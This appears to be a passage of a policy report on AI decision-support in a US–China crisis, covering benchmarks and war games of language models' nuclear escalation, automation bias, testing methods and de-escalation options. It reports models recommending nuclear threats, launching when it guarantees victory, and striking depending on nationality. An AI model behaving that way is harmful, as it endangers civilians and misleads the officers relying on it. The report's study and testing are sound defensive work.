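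Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, directs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She found the pattern disturbing and did not know what to make of it (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*).

That experiment had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues added them the same year, giving national-security experts and language models an identical US–China crisis with no nuclear options. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have long since replaced the models in both experiments, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they gave later researchers two things to measure: how far models escalate and how easily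 their advice changes.

### Asking the same question again

CSIS and the company Scale AI tested models with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, instead of a war game. Their first benchmark put about 400 foreign-policy scenarios to seven models and produced 66,473 data points. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that the Chinese model Qwen2 picked the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time, and that two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory. Some models were more likely to advise the United States, France and Britain to escalate than Russia or China.

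The nuclear follow-up appeared in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They put each question to eight American and Chinese models five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either.

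No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of these answers. Threats to use them were much more common. Together, threats and use made up between 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, CSIS had said that DeepSeek, another Chinese model, recommended nuclear use more than 10 per cent of the time. That figure came from an earlier account of the study, which covered seven models, and the August paper does not support it.

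For a staff, the more troubling result is that models often contradicted themselves. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If Indo-Pacific Command and the Pentagon each ask that model once, there is a 32 per cent chance that they get conflicting advice, and each may assume that the other has better information.

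A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of those answers.

Naming a different country changed the advice more than adding alarming sentences did. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This is not necessarily bias, since states have different nuclear policies, and in a closely read sample, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The earlier benchmark, by contrast, found some models more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States. The two studies used different models and questions, so staff cannot assume that a model's leanings on one subject carry over to another.

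Jensen and colleagues measured how much the models' advice varied, and their evidence on that is strong. Neither benchmark can show that a model gave bad advice, because escalation is sometimes right and they had no answers from human experts to compare with the models'.

### Whether better instructions help

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is overdone because users can reduce it. They rebuilt the 2024 war game around Mistral-7B, a small model that made for a hard test because it had little safety training. They changed either its instructions or its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. The table gives the average escalation score for each country over ten runs.

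| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Told to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The new instructions had large effects, though they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. With the de-escalation instruction, the model stopped using nuclear weapons altogether. A summary of research on escalation, about as long, lowered the average by only 8 per cent, so the model evidently responded better to being given a task than to being given information.

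But a low score does not show that a model gave good advice, because the researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always gave in would have scored very well. Lowering the temperature is also only a partial remedy, since the models in the first CSIS benchmark differed widely from one another even at a temperature of zero. If a sentence or two in the prompt can make a model so much gentler, another sentence could presumably make it harsher, and a tired officer might write one without noticing.

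### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

An officer asking an AI model for advice would naturally mention a deadline. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that a deadline coincided with a drastic change in one model's behavior. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

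On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 steps adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. The models were shown a description of each step but not its value, which ranged from −95 for surrender, through 0 for going back to the start line, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

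Nine games had no deadline short of a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Median of the highest step it reached | 175 | 900 |
| Average step | 78 | 200 |

In Payne's (2026) *Shall we play a game?*, GPT-5.2 held back while its opponents took territory in games without a deadline, but struck late and hard when there was one. In one of the deadline games, it called the risk "high but rational under existential stakes". The deadline in effect made GPT-5.2 as aggressive as its rivals, Claude and Gemini, already were. It hardly changed how forceful those two models were, with Claude's average step going from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180.

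Eight of the 30 steps were concessions of some kind, but none of the three chose one in any of the 21 games. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent backed down on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

The deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 was more dangerous in games that had one, because those games also had more desperate stories. In one, the model read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another, whoever held more ground on turn 15 would get all of a vital mineral deposit. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The games do show that a model can look cautious in one trial and turn very aggressive in another, even with the same armed forces.

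### What the 95 per cent counts

Press coverage reduced the study to one figure, 95 per cent, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's own release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to signalling in the headline but to actual nuclear use in a later quotation. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* applies it to the firing of nuclear weapons.

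| Account | What happened in 95% of games |
|---|---|
| Payne, in the results | Both sides made at least a nuclear signal |
| Payne, in the discussion | At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons |
| King's College London, headline | The models chose nuclear signalling |
| Panda and Reddie | At least one side signalled, and tactical use followed in 95% |
| HotHardware | At least one side fired a nuclear weapon |

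The first two figures are both in the paper, and each equals 20 of the 21 games. In every game, at least one side signalled. The game without tactical use must be the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond a signal.

Payne's count of games with "tactical use" may include some in which a side only made threats. Payne counts any move with a value of 450 or more, and 450 is a tactical strike on a military target. But the steps at 850 and 950 are threats against cities and final warnings, which a side can issue without having fired anything. A nuclear weapon therefore went off in at most 20 games.

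Some of the escalation was also accidental. Once a side had reached the nuclear steps, each of its moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher, and accidents never pushed a move down. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen lesser steps in both, and only Gemini chose such a war deliberately. The post adds that even the most aggressive model made moves at or above the tactical threshold in at most 11 per cent of its turns. The phrase "nuclear use in 95 per cent of games" can easily make readers think such moves were much more frequent.

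### Do the models escalate, or do the games?

Under Payne's scoring, the side that took the more escalatory action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded would have automatically lost territory, so the models' refusal to concede may reflect the rules as much as their training.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a looser game in which two nuclear powers with an old border dispute, Red and Blue, set their own aims and could make any move they liked. They avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two countries still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. But when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. Each version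 was run only a few times, so the results are only suggestive, but they fit other evidence.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, built a game in which a nuclear launch always wins. The model advises a nuclear power on the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate, and the instructions mention neither civilians nor ethics. GPT-5.2 was tested in this game, in Payne's games and in the nuclear benchmark, so one model can be compared across very different designs.

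| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions, with nothing to win | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long contest for territory | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A shorter contest with higher stakes | Crossed it in 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | A last move on which launching guarantees victory | Launched in 100% of runs |

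The percentages are not strictly comparable because they are shares of different things (answers, games and runs). Still, the same model almost never chose nuclear use in one test and always chose it in another, and the obvious explanation is the difference in test design.

Panda and Reddie instead point to the models' training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Michaels, who studies nuclear strategy, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945, and argues that scenarios should include the political obstacles to using them. If the training texts omit these obstacles, a model may omit them too. League and Dawson concede that they cannot use their games to distinguish this explanation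 from their own, and both could be true.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports less dramatic outcomes in other simulations, where nuclear use was usually limited and the most common endings were stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. That is a good reason not to use the games to forecast a crisis between Washington and Beijing, but they are still relevant to choosing software. Blaming the results on the game's aims shouldn't reassure a staff much, because a real staff has aims too. A president who says "get the vessel back" gives the model an aim, roughly as League and Dawson did with Red.

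### Different languages and newer models

American and Chinese officers would ask questions in different languages, and the language alone might change the answers. When Touchent's model was already certain to win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In an evenly balanced contest, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. The language Claude reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In Japanese, it often wrote about moral cost and the loss of millions of lives, which the instructions had not mentioned. Five of the nine models tested launched in most runs regardless of language.

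Touchent tried English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, but not Chinese, so the results can't show whether a PLA staff would get milder or harsher advice than an American one from the same model.

All of these models have successors, and tests of the newer ones are still rough. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, November 2026) describes an informal trial of five current models. In one scenario, an enemy battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the people near the battery were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, and never when the names were reversed.

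One writer's experiment with a few dozen runs cannot settle much, and the pattern was weaker in a smaller model from the same company and absent from a larger one. But it is a reason not to assume that the problem is gone in newer models. An American staff might not notice this kind of bias, because the advice would look like loyalty.

### The people who take the advice

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear decisions. The Shenzhen agreement between Trump and Xi points the same way. Since governments do not propose to let a language model run a crisis, a model can do harm mainly by influencing the person who reads its advice.

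The usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or over evidence against it. Al-Sibai reports that experts fear leaders with the power to launch nuclear weapons could come to rely on AI so heavily that they would launch them on its advice. Automation bias also limits how much a better model can help. If a model gives bad advice in 10 cases out of 100, a sceptical officer who catches seven of them misses three, while a deferential one who catches two misses eight. If a new model gives bad advice in only five cases, the deferential officer, still catching one in five, misses four, which is one more than the sceptic missed with the old model.

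A language model's mistakes are harder to catch than the senseless missile counts on US warning screens in June 1980, because they usually sound plausible. PLA officers who have never fought would also have less experience to check the software against. The PLA may officially keep its commanders in charge, but a nervous subordinate may find it safer to follow the software, since he alone would be blamed if he overruled it and was wrong.

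Evidence from human players is mixed. The experts in Lamparth's study could be less aggressive than the models, and officials in the 2023 CSIS games looked for ways to slow operations down, so people may well temper a model's advice. However, Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes one of Schneider's crisis games, from 2018, in which some players wanted to let a computer decide whether to retaliate in a fast-moving nuclear conflict. They wanted this without any model persuading them, because they feared losing contact with their forces and acting too late.

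A government might want its rival to think that it relies on machines. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automation appeared to make nuclear threats more credible because it reduced human control. This is close to Schelling's idea of a threat that the side making it does not fully control. It would give leaders a reason to exaggerate their dependence on AI in public, which could frighten the other side into rushing its decisions.

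### What a staff should test first

Much of the testing is simple enough for ordinary staff to do in peacetime. Officers can ask the model the same question many times, shuffle the options and count how often the advice changes. Jensen and colleagues do not say how much agreement is enough, so commanders would have to set their own standard. It should be stricter for advice about using force than for advice about whom to telephone.

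Next, officers can change the deadline, the aim, the countries' names or the language, one at a time. Some changes in the advice will be reasonable. A shorter deadline should rule out slow options, for instance, but should not make a nuclear threat more attractive. If swapping "China" for "the United States" reverses a recommendation, someone should be able to identify a real difference between the two countries that explains it.

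The list of options also needs checking. In a test that added "none of the above" to a sample of the benchmark's questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. They then usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure. If staff make a model choose between sending the warship and abandoning the vessel, it may not suggest a compromise.

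CSIS wants Washington and Beijing to commit to such tests for any AI that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions. The tests would also check for invented facts and for vulnerability to misleading text planted by an adversary. Neither government would have to show the other its models or secrets, but each would have to trust the other's reported results unless they agreed on common questions and published the answers.

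Testing the model alone would miss automation bias. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for experimental war games on how decision-support AI might change a nuclear crisis. A staff could run a small one by giving half its officers the software, planting a serious error in the advice and seeing who notices. To measure anchoring directly, it could also compare officers who write down their own options before consulting the model with officers who consult it first. An earlier American war game, Proud Prophet (1983), ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

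These checks have to be run on the system the staff will really use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, because any of these can change the answers. They also have to be repeated whenever the supplier updates the model. A headquarters that cannot keep up would be wiser to let the software sort reports and look for objections, and have its officers draft and rank the options.

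## Choosing a response that leaves both sides a way out

The president has four basic options over the disabled uncrewed vessel, whether officers or software draft them: do nothing visible, protest, answer in kind, or escalate in the hope of ending the matter quickly. The choice would be harder if an American sailor had gone aboard that morning to repair a sensor and had been missing since the Chinese cutter hit the vessel.

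### Four responses

Doing nothing in public keeps the other options open. It lets Beijing treat the collision as an accident while American diplomats ask questions in private. But Chinese leaders may take it for either calm or fear. In *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, Tønnesson (2023) found that over three decades, in the South China Sea and elsewhere, China tended to back down, amid heavy rhetoric, when a major clash loomed, and to move forward where it saw a chance to do so without much resistance. An unanswered collision might therefore invite a second. With a sailor in the water, Washington also has to search, so it cannot avoid acting visibly.

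With a protest, Washington can put its objection on record without moving a ship. It signals to Beijing that it cares about the collision but is not yet ready to use force over it. Beijing can easily ignore a private protest, and it may react badly to a public, angry one even if it believes it. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey of Indo-Pacific experts, who considered a hypothetical crisis before and after Beijing issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and permitted street demonstrations. Afterwards the experts thought China more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but the policies they favoured generally shifted against Beijing's interests. The survey tested reactions to Chinese rather than American anger, but Chinese officials might well react the same way to an American president's threats.

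Responding in kind shows that Washington will resist but intends to go no further than Beijing did. An equivalent response is hard to find here because the nearest American ship is a destroyer, and Beijing would probably see sending it against a coast guard cutter as escalation. Disabling a Chinese uncrewed vessel would be a closer match, but it would not help find the missing sailor.

Escalating early could mean sending the destroyer, with fighters overhead, to drive off the cutter and take the vessel in tow before Chinese reinforcements arrive. This signals that Washington will risk a fight to get its way. It works if Chinese leaders do not want a fight and can explain a retreat at home. A 2015 survey experiment in China, reported in *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017), gives some reason to doubt that they could explain a retreat. It described a hypothetical conflict with Japan,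 and the responses suggested that American military threats could make the public more hostile and prevent de-escalation.

Researchers have not found a rule for choosing among these responses. In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) coded who did what to whom in 475 crises and estimated whether each kind of action tended to lengthen or shorten a crisis. Neither of Jervis's models, deterrence or spiral, held in its classic form. The researchers point out that the same move, such as sending warships to a coast, has preceded calm in one crisis and trouble in another. The length of a crisis is also an imperfect measure of its danger, since a crisis can end quickly when one side wins.

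### Thirteen guidelines, some of which conflict

The Quincy Institute's manual offers thirteen guidelines, which Swaine calls rules of thumb. The table groups them by purpose.

| Purpose | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Keep in contact | Maintain direct channels and send clear, specific signals. Answer outreach promptly, and do not assume that early silence is hostile. |
| Keep the dispute small | Pursue limited aims by limited means, without ultimatums or threats to core interests. Be pragmatic and leave room to back down. Divide large disputes into smaller ones. |
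| Control the pace | Keep military options flexible, escalate slowly and match the other side's moves, but not mechanically. Let some provocations pass. Think ahead about unintended consequences. Remember that the advantages of a fast offensive tempt both sides to take risks. |
| Check one's own judgement | Watch for groupthink. Recognise that showing a desire for peace can conflict with showing a readiness to fight. Learn which dates, events and names matter to the other side. Do not assume that it knows its own limits, or that either side has more resolve. |

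Swaine sees the central problem as how a government can show resolve without provoking escalation, and willingness to compromise without looking weak. Some of the guidelines conflict for this reason.

Governments should not match each other's moves mechanically, because misperception can turn matching into escalation. Suppose each government sees the other's moves as 20 per cent more aggressive than intended and answers with exactly what it saw. A move of strength 10 looks like 12 and draws a reply of 12, which looks like 14.4. After six replies, the moves are about three times as strong as the first, although both governments believe they have only been matching. If each instead answers with 80 per cent of what it saw, the moves shrink to about 8 after six replies.

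Responding less forcefully than the other side is risky, because an opponent who is testing how much he can get away with will see it as encouragement. Washington could reasonably match only those moves that would otherwise bring Beijing a lasting gain, let the others pass, and tell Beijing privately that it has done so. Washington would probably have to show this restraint first, because Chinese leaders have generally kept to a rather rigid tit for tat, which Swaine thinks can get in the way of de-escalation.

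The advice to show resolve is easier to reconcile with the advice to avoid ultimatums. An ultimatum combines a demand, a deadline and a threat. A demand for the vessel by nightfall, for example, requires Chinese leaders either to obey in public or to defy the president. Ultimatums can lead both governments into what Swaine calls a "commitment trap", in which leaders cannot drop their threats or demands without political damage. Washington can show resolve more safely by announcing what it will do itself, such as searching until the sailor is found, which requires nothing of Beijing.

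Drawing a red line is a slower way of making the same threat. A Carnegie Endowment memorandum (2025) calls red lines ill-suited to China's grey-zone pressure (coercion short of open force). A coast guard patrol that moves a mile closer each month never does enough in one day to justify the threatened punishment, so the government that drew the line eventually has to overreact or retreat.

### The case for moving early and hard

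Some American strategists think that slow, matched steps would help Beijing. *Project Atom 2025* (Williams, MacKenzie and Tiedens, 2025), a study from the Project on Nuclear Issues at CSIS, collects five competing strategies for managing escalation with China. Two of its contributors, Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute and Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy, argue for firmness.

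Schake argues that preventing escalation cannot be a goal in itself, because the only sure way to prevent it is to give up whatever the dispute is about. Beijing also gains by moving fast. If it can seize something before Washington reacts, the United States has to reverse a gain, which is harder than preventing one. While Washington debates, Beijing can frighten American allies into staying out and persuade Russia, Iran and North Korea to help. A slow reply may also convince Chinese leaders that they are winning and lead them to go further, for example from a blockade to an invasion.

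Costlow objects to matching because it is predictable. PLA strategists write about controlling the timing, pace and scope of a conflict, and an American response they expected confirms that they can. Costlow would have Washington surprise them, at a risk it can accept, by revealing a secret capability, changing tactics or escalating in an unexpected way. If Beijing thinks Washington is indecisive, Washington should act decisively. Chinese leaders should always be able to imagine their situation getting worse if they persist and better if they stop.

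Some evidence supports this view. Tønnesson's finding that China advances where it meets little resistance fits it well. In October 2025 the Heritage Foundation ran an exercise about a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay and Peters (2026) report in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* that early American reluctance to risk escalation in the exercise was counterproductive and ended in conventional defeat.

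But that exercise introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a high-intensity war, so it is weak evidence about a collision with an uncrewed vessel. Costlow also writes mainly about a war for Taiwan and assumes that a country able to handle such a war could handle lesser cases. Schake considers incidents at sea and thinks they would be unlikely to escalate automatically because the political stakes are high. Each government would rush to blame the other, and a clumsy American response could let China cast itself as the injured party.

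The most relevant statistics come from *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (2024), in which Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues analysed the opening moves in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. They concluded that escalating to de-escalate is unlikely to work when no side faces grave damage or a threat to its existence. In these low-stakes crises, the other side tends to respond in kind to both restraint and force. But they also found that a challenger's non-violent moves carry less risk of escalation when it has visible military strength and resolve. The findings therefore support having strong forces nearby more than using them early.

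In their explanation, restraint makes a government's promises more believable but its threats less so. Quick violence does the opposite, and it also makes it harder for the opponent to retreat, because its public and allies will worry that backing down invites further attacks. The data cover many kinds of states, few of them nuclear powers the size of the US or China, so they indicate general tendencies but don't predict what Beijing would do.

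Surprising the PLA is especially risky. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Planning for Escalation* says it is unclear how PLA officers would handle a situation they had not put through their elaborate planning process. An unexpected American move might shake their confidence, as Costlow hopes. It might also confirm their suspicions about American intentions, and they would have no prepared response that was known to be limited.

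Washington could go further and make Beijing run more risks by giving American forces looser rules of engagement (the standing orders on when a unit may use force) or by no longer restraining Taiwan's statements about independence. Schake concedes that this would need clear policy and skilful execution that may be out of reach, and that failure would probably leave Washington worse off and its allies more worried. Economic punishment avoids gunfire but takes time to hurt. In 2024 Donald Trump spoke of taxing China at 150 to 200 per cent if it went into Taiwan, but such a tax could not decide a crisis within a day.

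Adam Mount, an independent scholar, argues instead in Project Atom that a government needs credible ways to escalate and equally credible ways to promise that it will not. Mount would make the threat credible with conventional forces able to keep the PLA off Taiwan, and the promise credible with public statements, made in peacetime, of what American forces will not do. In a crisis, Chinese officers could check those statements against what the forces did. This credibility would take longer to build than a reputation for surprise, but it gives the other side a reason to stop.

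Rebecca Shrimpton, an Australian analyst, adds that allies can widen the choice of responses because they interpret China's limits differently and may have ways to de-escalate that Washington lacks. For example, a Japanese coast guard ship might search for the sailor without causing the offence that a destroyer would, although Beijing might see its presence as proof of a joint plan. Schake would even let allies veto American actions, to make the allies more comfortable and more responsible for the outcome.

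The study's editors recommend more reliance on nuclear weapons, which Mount opposes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge support from Northrop Grumman, which makes nuclear bombers and missiles. This is a reason to be more cautious about the study's advice on what Washington should buy than about its contributors' views on how crises unfold.

The two schools disagree less than they seem to about a real attack. If landing ships are crossing the Strait, Schake and Costlow have the better argument, because every hour of matched protest helps Beijing. Swaine's argument is stronger when nobody yet knows what caused an incident. A president may be unable to tell at first which of these is happening, so the value of waiting a few more hours depends on what the president could learn in that time.

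### The missing sailor, hour by hour

The collision happens at nine in the morning in Taipei and Beijing, about nine hours before dark. A Chinese tug is eight hours away, and an American destroyer is three hours away. The collision was an accident caused by a steering fault that turned the American vessel across the cutter's bow, but American engineers need eight hours to find this out. Chinese leaders need eleven hours to agree on a position. The sailor is alive and wearing a life jacket.

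The table follows two sequences of moves from these same facts. An asterisk marks a choice that another six hours would probably have changed.

| Hours after collision | Towards a settlement | Towards a clash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Washington tells Beijing it is starting a search and proposes that neither side touch the vessel until the search ends | The president publicly demands the sailor and the vessel by nightfall* |
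| 4 | The destroyer sets out, announcing by radio that it is looking for a missing person | The destroyer sets out with fighters overhead |
| 5 | A Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message and says the cutter will keep clear of the vessel | The Eastern Theatre Command sends a frigate* |
| 7 | The destroyer arrives, stays well away from the vessel and searches, as does the cutter | The destroyer arrives and stops between the cutter and the vessel |
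| 8 | The tug arrives and waits | The tug gets a line aboard, and American sailors cut it* |
| 9 | Washington tells Beijing about the steering fault | The frigate arrives and aims its fire-control radar at the destroyer, which opens fire |
| 11 | Beijing replies that the search may go on, but that the vessel is in Chinese waters | Chinese leaders agree on a position about a collision and learn that they have a battle |
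| 20 | The cutter finds the sailor | Nobody has searched since dusk |
| Day 6 | A commercial salvage ship takes the vessel to a third country | Both governments are counting their dead |

By waiting six hours, the president would have learned that the American vessel had turned into the cutter's path, and would have had little reason to make the demand. The theatre command sent a frigate while its political leaders were still working out whom to blame. Six hours later, those leaders would have had a position and could have considered whether sending a frigate suited it. If the tug had started six hours further away, it would have arrived after both governments had finished their first assessment, and sailors from the two countries would not have been struggling over a rope before then.

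More time would not have improved every decision. If Washington had waited six more hours to start searching, the destroyer would have arrived in the dark and the sailor might have died. So the president has to separate the decisions. The search has to begin at once, but the questions of who is to blame and who gets the vessel can wait if someone deliberately postpones them.

In the first sequence, Washington gained time by proposing that nobody touch the vessel, which removed the deadline the tug had created. It could also have gained time on its own if its operators were able to erase the vessel's data remotely, because it would then lose less by letting the tug take the vessel and could leave that decision until the next day.

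Neither ending was certain. Beijing could have accepted the American proposal and then towed the vessel away in the dark. Washington would have lost some equipment and learned something about Beijing's aims, though people who favour early firmness would say it should have known them already. In the other sequence, the frigate's captain could have turned away, and the destroyer could have brought the vessel home by midnight. But that plan risked a battle, whereas the first risked only the loss of a machine. Restraint can also bring gains. Mazarr argues in *U.S.–China Relations in the Tank* that a good response to a crisis can strengthen the American position in the wider rivalry. Allies would probably also remember which government had stayed calm.

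### How crises end

In Project Atom, Mike Albertson of the Center for Global Security Research argues that governments have to build the "off-ramps" from a crisis, which officials often discuss as though they already existed. Governments would first look for moments when both sides are likely to be stuck, and pick those at which both might want to stop. Then they would prepare a way out, work out how to point it out to the other side, and ask why its leader would take it. Governments can learn little about this from American war games, because organisers with limited time and money push players on to the next escalation.

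Just after one side has escalated sharply, it wants to exploit its advantage, and an offer to settle from the other side looks like surrender. Albertson expects offers to work better after several rounds of attacks have gained neither side much, or when support for the fight is fading in both countries. By that reasoning, an American offer an hour after the destroyer opened fire would probably come too soon, and more people would die before a later one succeeded, which is a strong argument for settling before the first shot.

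A government can end a crisis without resolving the dispute behind it. A volume from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes successful crisis management as merely defusing the crisis and lowering the risk of escalation. The status of Taiwan, or of the waters to its east, can stay as disputed as before.

The natural first step is to separate rescue from sovereignty, since Chinese players have drawn that distinction in simulations. The two sides can agree to search without taking a position on who owns the sea, and the search gives their crews a shared task. They would still have to deal with the vessel later. An encouraging precedent, though in less sensitive waters, came in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and China returned it within a week.

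Early in simulated crises, Chinese players have also proposed that neither side seek to benefit at the other's expense, that each give full notice before acting, and that neither change the situation on the ground over the long term. Swaine accepts that some people will find these principles self-serving and unrealistic, but thinks the last one in particular could encourage restraint. Its effect depends on the date from which the situation is frozen. If the two governments count from the morning of the collision, Washington would be agreeing not to disturb China's coast guard patrols east of Taiwan. An earlier date, before June 2026, would require Beijing to withdraw its ships, which it would refuse to do. Limiting the freeze to the area around the vessel and the length of the search avoids having to choose between these dates.

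An ambiguous apology can settle a dispute over blame, as the letter of regret did after the Hainan collision. It lets each government describe the apology differently to its own public, but this has become harder now that anyone can translate the other side's news in seconds. The right wording would also be harder to find if the American vessel were at fault, because Washington would then have an actual mistake to apologize for, and its lawyers would worry about compensation.

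With parallel statements, the two governments don't have to agree on a shared text. Each publishes its own version after showing it to the other. Washington could say that it had recovered its vessel from international waters, and Beijing that it had permitted a salvage company to remove a hazard from waters under its jurisdiction. The two governments did something similar in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, where each set out its own views in separate paragraphs. The statements must agree on the few facts that anyone can check, such as the time of the collision and the condition of the sailor, and both governments must decline to comment when a reporter reads them the other's version.

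Private bargains can include terms that neither leader could defend in public, such as the 1962 promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. Washington might quietly keep its uncrewed vessels further from Chinese patrols for six months, in return for Chinese captains keeping their distance. The Quincy Institute proposes a "non-conversation" channel for sensitive exchanges, in which one or two people close to each government, ideally former officials, get to know each other well enough to speak frankly without committing anyone. Such a channel has existed before and helped considerably, but none exists today. But a secret bargain may leak, and one made without Taipei or Tokyo could damage American alliances more than the loss of the vessel.

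Leaders also have to justify a settlement at home. Quek and Johnston found that a Chinese leader might do this by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, stressing the economic cost of war, or accepting mediation by the United Nations. Their survey is more than a decade old and concerned Japan, and the Chinese public may be less forgiving about Taiwan. Still, an American negotiator could use the list to avoid ruling out explanations that Beijing may need. CSIS's *We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises* recommends preparing two things before a crisis begins: third-party mediation and "narrative manipulation", which means shaping the story each public hears. A technical inquiry by a neutral maritime body would serve both purposes here, because it would take weeks and neither leader would have to accept blame in the meantime.

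All of these arrangements take at least a few hours to negotiate, and most take days. Meanwhile the destroyer, the cutter and the frigate remain within sight of one another, and their captains, or the automated systems they have switched on, can end the negotiation by opening fire.

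## Keeping control of autonomous weapons and forward units

The captain of the destroyer would not need Washington's permission to fire. American standing rules of engagement give every commander the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. When the Chinese frigate aims its fire-control radar at the destroyer, the captain has to decide whether that counts as hostile intent. A missile fired from ten nautical miles away at just under the speed of sound would arrive in about a minute. The captain could therefore, without disobeying any order, start a battle the president did not want.

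Rules of engagement are a mild form of pre-delegation, which means giving lower commanders or machines, before a crisis begins, the authority to use force. Governments delegate because some attacks, such as missiles crossing the Taiwan Strait, would leave leaders too little time to decide. But governments do not always agree on what the authority covers. Sacks notes that Taiwan has committed not to fire the first shot. In October 2022, however, its then defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said it would treat the entry of Chinese aircraft or drones into its airspace as a first strike. Some Chinese officials have implied that merely sending a navy ship could count as one, so each side could open fire believing that the other had struck first.

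The table compares four ways of giving up a decision in advance.

| | What leaders settle beforehand | What decides to fire | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship | What counts as hostile intent | The captain | Until the captain gives the order |
| Remotely piloted drone | The permitted targets | An operator far away | Until the operator fires |
| Air defence in automatic mode | The types of target, and when crews may switch it on | Software, with a crew watching | A few seconds before launch |
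| Autonomous weapon without a link | The target type, area and time limit | Software | When it loses contact |

The last two rows describe weapons already in service. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart's study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, lists several. Aegis, which American and Japanese warships carry, and Patriot, which Taiwan operates, are air defence systems that have worked semi-automatically for decades. Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it.

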